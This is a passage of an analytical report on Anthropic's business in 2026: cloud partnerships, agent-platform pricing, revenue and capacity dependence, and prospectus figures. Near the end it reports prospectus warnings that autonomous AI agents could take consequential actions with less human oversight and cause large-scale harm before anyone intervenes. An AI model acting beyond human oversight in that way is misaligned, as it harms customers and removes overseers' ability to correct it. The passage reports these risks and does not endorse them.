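Microsoft has more at stake with OpenAI than with Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists a $250 billion commitment from OpenAI to buy computing on Azure, more than five times Anthropic's commitment. Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to businesses. Of the three cloud companies, it probably has the least reason to steer an undecided customer towards Claude.

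### Buying the model or buying the platform

Amazon and Google each sell Claude both as a model that they run and as a platform that Anthropic runs. Only the platform includes Claude Managed Agents, so customers who buy the model supply their own harness or use the cloud company's agent tools. Microsoft Foundry doesn't include Managed Agents, although Anthropic runs Claude there.

Token prices give customers little reason to prefer one route. On Anthropic's price list of 31 August, a million input tokens for Claude Opus 5 cost $5 whether the customer bought them directly or from any of the three cloud companies. There were differences for customers with special requirements:

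- **Location:** Keeping the processing in a particular region added 10% on Amazon and Google. Amazon's separate cloud for US government work cost 20% more. The Microsoft list had only the worldwide price.
- **Batch processing:** Amazon and Google offered the half-price batch rate for Opus 5, but the Microsoft list had no batch prices.

A customer is more likely to choose a cloud company because of an existing spending commitment. If the online shop bought the Claude Platform on AWS for this reason, its bill would be in "Claude Consumption Units", worth one cent each. A night of 300 repairs costing $163 in total would appear as 16,300 units.

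Anthropic may have to wait for its customers' money when the cloud companies collect the payments. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of it, up from 42% a year earlier, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. Anthropic warned investors that a dispute or delay could hurt its cash flow even when it has its own contract with the customer.

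The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms. This could help a company like Google price its own models or agent services against Claude, though Anthropic describes this only as a risk.

The division between Bedrock and the Claude Platform may be weakening. The version of Claude Managed Agents that Anthropic previewed on Bedrock in December could suit companies that require Amazon to handle their data.

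### How the rival agent platforms differ

AgentCore, Google's Agent Platform and Foundry Agent Service do much the same job as Claude Managed Agents, and OpenAI sells a similar product, the Agents API. The details below about the cloud companies' products date from late 2025, and some have probably changed since.

The products differed mainly in which models they could run. Claude Managed Agents ran only Claude. AgentCore, which Amazon released for general use in October 2025, accepted agents that used any company's models, including those Amazon did not sell. Google's platform could run agents built on Gemini, Claude or other models, and Microsoft offered OpenAI's models alongside others. OpenAI built its hosted agent tools around its own models.

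The cloud companies also left more of the harness work to customers. With AgentCore and Google's platform, a customer typically brought its own harness, often built on an open-source framework, and the cloud company supplied the machines. Microsoft had a ready-made harness and was testing a way for customers to bring their own. The online shop could have kept its harness when it changed models, but would have had to maintain it.

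Amazon and Google charged for processor time and memory rather than a flat price per session-hour. At launch, AgentCore cost about 9 cents an hour for each processor in use and 1 cent an hour for each gigabyte of memory. The shop's 300 half-hour repairs, with one processor and two gigabytes each, would have cost about $16 a night if the processors were always busy, or about $7 if they spent two-thirds of the time waiting for the model. Anthropic's runtime fee for the same work is $12. All of these amounts are small compared with the $150 for tokens.

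The cloud companies have an advantage in managing identity and permissions. For example, a business that keeps its data on Azure already uses Microsoft's system to decide which employees and programs may read each database, and can add an agent to that system. With Claude Managed Agents, it also has to set up a vault and connections to its databases. The cloud companies' basic services had also left testing by the end of 2025, but Claude Managed Agents was still in beta a year later.

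In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI said they would build an environment on Bedrock for running agents based on OpenAI's models. Amazon also sells OpenAI a great deal of computing power. The tracker AIStockWire counts $248 billion in Amazon contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves $138 billion for OpenAI, although the tracker counts some contracts at their maximum value.

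### Has Anthropic moved up?

On one view, Claude Managed Agents changed Anthropic's position relative to the cloud companies. A company that sells only a model supplies one component, and the cloud company sells the customer everything around it. Anthropic now also sells the harness, sandbox, storage and vault, so it competes with AgentCore and the other platforms for the same work. VentureBeat argued that competition would shift from models to the control plane, which supports this view.

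The other view is that Anthropic still depends on the cloud companies for computing power and customers, and that these companies earn money whichever platform wins. The shop's overnight repairs show how both views can be right.

Suppose the shop buys Claude on Bedrock and runs its agent on AgentCore. Amazon gets the hosting fee, plus a share of the $150 the shop spends on tokens. Amazon and Google kept an average of about 16 cents per dollar in 2025, which would give Amazon about $24. If the shop switches to Claude Managed Agents and pays Anthropic directly, Amazon loses the hosting fee and its share of the token spending.

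But in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of training models. At that rate, about $95 of the shop's $163 goes to Anthropic's suppliers, one of which is Amazon. Amazon would rather the shop used AgentCore, but if the shop leaves, Amazon still benefits as Anthropic's supplier and part owner.

### Dependence for capacity

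Anthropic was still short of computing power for some customers in November. Patience cites a Futurum survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figures for ChatGPT and Gemini were 37% and 32%. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain all of the difference, because plan allowances depend partly on price, and customers who run agents for hours are more likely to reach them.

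Anthropic also buys capacity from SpaceX's AI business. The payments will reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity Anthropic ordered has been delivered, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. That is about $37 billion a year, more than the $34 billion average of the three cloud companies' minimums. But after early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can't rely on this capacity as it can on the cloud companies'.

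Supply from smaller companies looks even less certain. Patience notes that Anthropic may end a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a lease deadline, and that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing that Nscale has not found. If such deals fail, Anthropic will depend more on the three big companies. Patience argues that using several suppliers protects Anthropic, but that the big companies can still influence its costs and prices because they control most of the capacity.

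Anthropic tells investors that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors in which they have invested. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about. The minimum-spending agreements offer Anthropic some protection, but they don't help much if the computing capacity arrives a year late.

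### Dependence for customers

Anthropic's reliance on cloud companies for sales grew until mid-2026. Their marketplaces accounted for 11% of its revenue in 2023, and Amazon and Google alone accounted for 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The share for all the marketplaces was 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). But Lichtenberg gives 44% for the first nine months.

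That means the marketplaces' share of revenue fell sharply in the third quarter, to about 40%. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half and $17.0 billion in the third quarter. Marketplace sales were therefore about $7.8 billion in the first half and $14.6 billion over nine months, which leaves $6.8 billion for the third quarter. Rounding could move the 40% figure by one or two points. Direct sales were about $10.1 billion in the quarter, more than in the whole first half.

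This is the best financial evidence that Anthropic is becoming less dependent on its resellers. It doesn't show that Claude Managed Agents was responsible, because direct sales also include subscriptions, Claude Code and ordinary requests to the model. One quarter is also too short to establish a trend.

Selling through the cloud companies may have become more expensive for Anthropic. In 2025 it paid Amazon and Google about $351 million on $2.16 billion of sales, or 16 cents per dollar. Lichtenberg, citing Bloomberg, reports that fees to cloud partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That increase alone equals about 35 cents per dollar on $7.8 billion of marketplace sales. Either the cloud companies now keep more than twice the share they kept in 2025, or the newer figure includes other payments.

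If all $2.7 billion was the cloud companies' share of sales, net reporting would have lowered Anthropic's revenue by at least 17%, well above the 6% to 10% that Axios's source gave. Anthropic's April run rate would then have been about $25 billion, roughly the same as OpenAI's before subtracting OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

In June, PitchBook (2026) rated the quality of Anthropic's revenue highly because it estimated that existing customers were spending at least 40% more than a year earlier. It warned that it would lower the rating significantly if growth without Google and Amazon fell below 20%.

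Claude's availability on all three clouds makes Anthropic less dependent on any one of them. In its April announcement, Anthropic called Claude "the only frontier AI model" available from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the later funding statement, it called Claude the first. The change suggests that at least one competitor's model was also available from all three, or soon would be, which would make Claude less distinctive for the cloud companies to sell.

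Anthropic could also gain customers by buying other software companies. Forrester expects it to have enough money after the listing to do this, put Claude in those companies' products and shut out competing models. Anthropic would then have customers who had never chosen between it and a cloud company, but it would also compete with more of the businesses that buy Claude.

### What market shares can and can't settle

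There are no reliable figures for how much business each hosted agent platform has won. VentureBeat's August survey put OpenAI and Google well ahead of Anthropic as main platforms for coordinating agents. The survey's results vary too much between rounds to be precise, but they don't indicate that Anthropic had overtaken the other platforms four months after the launch.

Claude looks much stronger as a model for writing software. penchan.co (2026) cites a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, in which Claude had 54% of the market for business coding tools, compared with 21% for OpenAI. The survey figures cover coding tools, not hosted agent platforms, and a bank could use Claude Code for its programmers while running its customer-service agents on Microsoft's platform.

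The two kinds of figures can also move in opposite directions. If the shop ran Claude on AgentCore, it would add to Claude's share of models and Amazon's share of agent platforms. Anthropic would still receive most of the token revenue if Amazon kept 16 or even 35 cents of each dollar. In this example, tokens are worth more than ten times as much as hosting, so Anthropic can afford to lose some customers to other platforms as long as their agents keep using Claude.

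## October and November 2026: what the filing to go public shows about the business

Before 26 October 2026, most of what outsiders knew about Anthropic's finances came from its announcements and from leaks. A company can choose what to announce, but its prospectus has to follow US accounting rules and describe whatever could seriously hurt the business, and people who buy the shares can sue if the prospectus misstates or omits something important. Anthropic therefore had to tell investors things it had no reason to announce, such as how easily its customers can leave.

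Anthropic amended the prospectus three times in November. The 2 November amendment added third-quarter results, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail. The accounts for the first nine months of 2026 are unaudited, so they are less reliable than audited full-year accounts would be.

Run-rate revenue falls outside the accounting rules. In the amendment of 10 November, Anthropic reported a figure of about $81 billion for the end of October. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) lists the caveats that came with it: nobody has independently verified the figure, holidays can move it, and it may include money from customers that Anthropic later finds breaking its usage policies. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, customers who broke the company's policies or commercial terms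 brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion.

### Who pays for Claude

At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 had spent over $1 million, and about 250 had spent over $10 million. These counts, from the prospectus, are stricter than the one Anthropic gave in April because they measure actual spending over a full year. The April count could include a business in the $1 million group based on a few weeks' spending.

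The 11,900 large customers paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of the twelve months' revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The roughly 40 million smaller customers averaged about $230 each. The online shop, with its annual bill of about $59,000, would be one of the smaller customers.

Anthropic also depends on a few very large accounts. No customer exceeded 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but the top five together accounted for about 25%, or an average of $1.7 billion each. In the third quarter, the top five accounted for 21%. If the same five customers led throughout, they accounted for about 29% in the first half, so Anthropic was becoming less dependent on them.

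Most of the growth seems to have come from customers Anthropic already had. It reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier, including those who had since left, were together spending about nine times as much. Third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier, so if the 900% applies to all of that revenue, those customers account for nearly three-quarters of it.

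Spending was much lower outside programming. Rijo reports from the prospectus that spending on Enterprise plans averaged less than $75 a month per employee who doesn't write code. Anthropic's figure for developers is $13 each per day of use, or about $260 over 20 working days. Even so, Anthropic told investors that companies had adopted Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, faster than they adopted Claude Code at the same stage.

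### No separate figure for Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents' contribution to Anthropic's revenue cannot be measured from these numbers. In the first nine months of 2026, usage fees brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion. The usage fees presumably include the service's charges, along with developers' other token purchases. Neither Rijo nor Sacra gives any revenue, session-hours or customer numbers for the service from the prospectus, and Sacra gives only its price.

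Publishing the income from the runtime fee would not solve the problem, because tokens make up most of a typical bill. A figure for tokens would also be hard to interpret, because customers might have bought the tokens anyway. The shop spends about $150 a night on tokens through the service. The service earned Anthropic only the $12 runtime fee if the shop would otherwise have built its own harness and bought the same tokens, but the whole $163 if it would otherwise have had no agent. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to compare customers who adopted the service with similar customers who did not.

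### A business close to breaking even

Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, meaning the costs of running the business exceeded revenue by that amount. It lost money in the first quarter but made an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
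| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Computing and infrastructure | about $3.4 billion | about $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.67 billion | +$0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |

Computing costs for the first two quarters, calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios, were $8.9 billion, or 55 cents of each dollar of revenue. Kahn gives a different breakdown, with $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for the computing behind research and development. Together, these come to $12.1 billion, which would mean only $1.35 of revenue for each dollar of computing. But Kahn also reports that Anthropic says it makes more than two dollars for each dollar it spends on computing infrastructure, which fits Sacra's figures for the second quarter. The $9.7 billion may include other research costs,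 such as salaries.

In the third quarter, total operating costs rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and Anthropic returned to a loss. It said this was mainly because it had spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and had recorded $2.0 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

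The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But they explain only part of the decline. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donations and employees' pay in shares, still fell from 19% to 15%. Expensive computing was largely responsible. Short-term contracts made up about half of the quarter's computing bill, and a 12% lower price on those contracts would have eliminated the operating loss.

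The shortage that customers had noticed in the spring thus affected the third quarter. Anthropic had not ordered enough capacity in advance, so it paid more to get some quickly. It expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, including its own data centres.

### Why growth slowed

Growth had to slow, because a company can't keep more than doubling its revenue every three months. But Anthropic's revenue also grew by fewer dollars in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second ($6.8 billion).

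Lower prices explain a little of this. Anthropic estimated that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without that reduction, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the prospectus, puts more weight on competition. In Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic's models had lost ground in practical quality, users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive. He also mentions claims that use falls in the summer. He expected growth to recover in the fourth quarter.

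The run rates give his forecast some early support. The rate rose only 9% in two months, from about $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September, and then rose about 14% in October alone. Growth of 14% a month would come to 48% over a quarter, which is the pace of the third quarter and far below that of the second. The July figure comes from an anonymous source and Ehsan calculated the September one, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. One good month is also weak evidence of a recovery, and Anthropic warned investors that growth in the run rate would slow, possibly sharply.

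### A net loss of $80.7 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, nearly five times its revenue. About $72 billion of the loss reflects a rise in the value of notes and similar instruments that investors can exchange for Anthropic shares, rather than money the company spent.

Suppose an investor lends a company $10 billion through a note that converts into shares. The company's value then triples, and the shares promised to the investor are worth $30 billion. Under the accounting rules that apply here, the company has to record the note at its new value, so it reports a $20 billion loss without paying out any cash. It will settle the debt by issuing shares, so the other shareholders bear the loss by owning a smaller part of the company.

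Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, which made its notes much more valuable. A smaller increase in their value accounted for $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, including $94 billion from this accounting adjustment.

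Cash flow is a better measure of whether the business can support itself. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, after using up about $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Mowshowitz is right that investors can learn very little about the business from the $80 billion. But his conclusion from the first-half figures that Anthropic is profitable is too generous, since the company had an operating loss of $1.26 billion over the nine months.

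### What Anthropic owes and what its customers have promised

The commitments are more serious than the net loss because Anthropic will have to pay them in cash. Published totals vary widely, mostly because they include different things.

| Total | What it counts | Version of the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| About $269 billion | Minimum spending with Amazon, Google and Microsoft | 26 October |
| About $276 billion | The same, after Google's minimum rose | 2 November |
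| $389.9 billion | The three cloud companies and SpaceX's AI business | 26 October |
| At least $475 billion | All major cloud suppliers, including Nscale and Lambda | 26 October |
| Up to $750 billion | Cloud suppliers and leases of computing chips | 26 October |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz's estimate of all computing commitments | 26 October |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases as of 30 September and later, including short-term ones and leases that have not begun | 2 November |

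The largest total, $389.9 billion, is the most complete, but Anthropic might not have to pay all of it. About $120 billion appears to come from the SpaceX agreement, which either side can cancel after early 2027, and the deals with Lambda and Nscale may fall through.

The payments also stretch over nearly two decades, with about $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $447.5 billion due before 2031. Anthropic can manage the first year. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line, and it sold shares in November. The day before it set the price, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a range of $70 to $78 for 825 million shares. Anthropic (2026) then priced 980 million shares at $83. Its own part of the sale comes to about $79 billion before fees.

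The commitments will be harder to cover in the following years, when they average about $116 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar of computing, as it did in the third quarter, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, or 2.5 times its October run rate. That growth is more plausible because the run rate grew ninefold in ten months, but it would have to come from customers who mostly haven't committed to spending anything.

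At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of purchases that Anthropic had yet to deliver, and by the end of September they had committed to $13.8 billion. Even if customers use all of that within a year, it is only a fifth of what Anthropic owed its suppliers over the same period. These commitments grew by 28% in the quarter while sales grew by 47%, so Anthropic's effort to sign customers to longer contracts was not keeping up with its sales.

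If the shop switched off its repair agent, Anthropic would immediately lose $163 a night and would still have to pay for the chips. Falling prices would have a similar effect. After a 20% cut in token prices, customers would have to buy 25% more tokens to bring in the same revenue. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments.

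The third quarter also shows why Anthropic might accept this risk. The company had too little capacity under long contracts, and the expensive capacity it used instead helped push it into a loss. Committing to too much capacity would be worse if demand fell, because Anthropic can let a short contract lapse after one bad quarter but has to honour a ten-year one.

### Could agents make demand steadier?

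Long-running agents might reduce the mismatch without any change in the contracts. An employee uses a chatbot only when she thinks of it, but the shop's repair agent uses tokens every night, so next month's bill is fairly easy to predict from this month's. A company that has reorganized its work around such an agent would also be unlikely to stop using it without a reason. An analyst quoted by Morningstar before the filing described Anthropic's revenue as "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", and agents are the use most likely to make it repeatable.

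The prospectus doesn't yet provide evidence of this. Retention of 900% shows that customers greatly increased their spending during a boom, but not how they would behave in a recession or after a competitor cut its prices. Anthropic's warning that holidays can move the run rate suggests that much of its revenue still depends on people being at their desks, since agents can keep working while people are away.

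Agents also make it easy for a customer to cut its usage sharply. A company has to change the habits of thousands of employees to reduce its use of a chatbot, but one manager can switch off 300 nightly repairs or move them to a cheaper model. Sacra says many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. It also cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic's Claude for Legal entered its market.

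Following customers over time would give better evidence. If agents make demand steadier, monthly spending should vary less at companies that run them unattended than at companies whose employees mostly use Claude themselves, and the difference should persist when growth is weak. Anthropic must have the data for this comparison, at least for sessions on its own machines.

### What Anthropic tells investors about agents

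Risk factors, the part of a prospectus that describes what could go wrong, take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's filing. The length is weak evidence of danger, because a company protects itself against lawsuits by listing every risk its lawyers can think of. Mowshowitz, who closely read the parts he considered relevant, thought Anthropic had played down the dangers of AI.

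The warnings about agents are more specific than most. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), which describes a draft of the prospectus, reports that customers and users could bring claims against Anthropic over what agents do, and that the law on such claims is unsettled. The agents have deep access to customers' systems and can run for days on their own, so a mistake or a security breach can do more harm than a wrong answer from a chatbot. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* adds that Anthropic is uncertain how far its contracts would protect it. According to Sacra, insurance might not cover a catastrophe either.

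Suppose the shop has an agent that issues refunds, the harness crashes at the wrong moment, and its replacement pays 5,000 customers twice. The shop gave the agent permission to issue refunds and did not tell it to check for earlier payments. Anthropic made the model and ran the harness. A court would have to decide how to divide the loss, with few earlier cases to guide it. If the shop had run the self-hosted version, Anthropic could argue more strongly that the shop was responsible for operating the harness, though the software would still be Anthropic's. Anthropic has probably increased the number of ways a failure can be its fault by selling the infrastructure as well as the model.

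Anthropic also warns that AI systems may take consequential actions "with less human oversight" as they become more autonomous, and could cause large-scale harm before anyone intervenes. It says its own safety measures might not keep up with how fast its models develop. In the November amendment, it added that it might "imminently" reach its safety policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research progress, which would trigger extra safety rules.

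Customers already find human oversight difficult in practice. Review was a bottleneck at the companies that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues interviewed, and a company that uses Anthropic's automatic permission setting lets the service approve some actions. If its agent then does something harmful overnight, Anthropic's own system may have carried out the last check.
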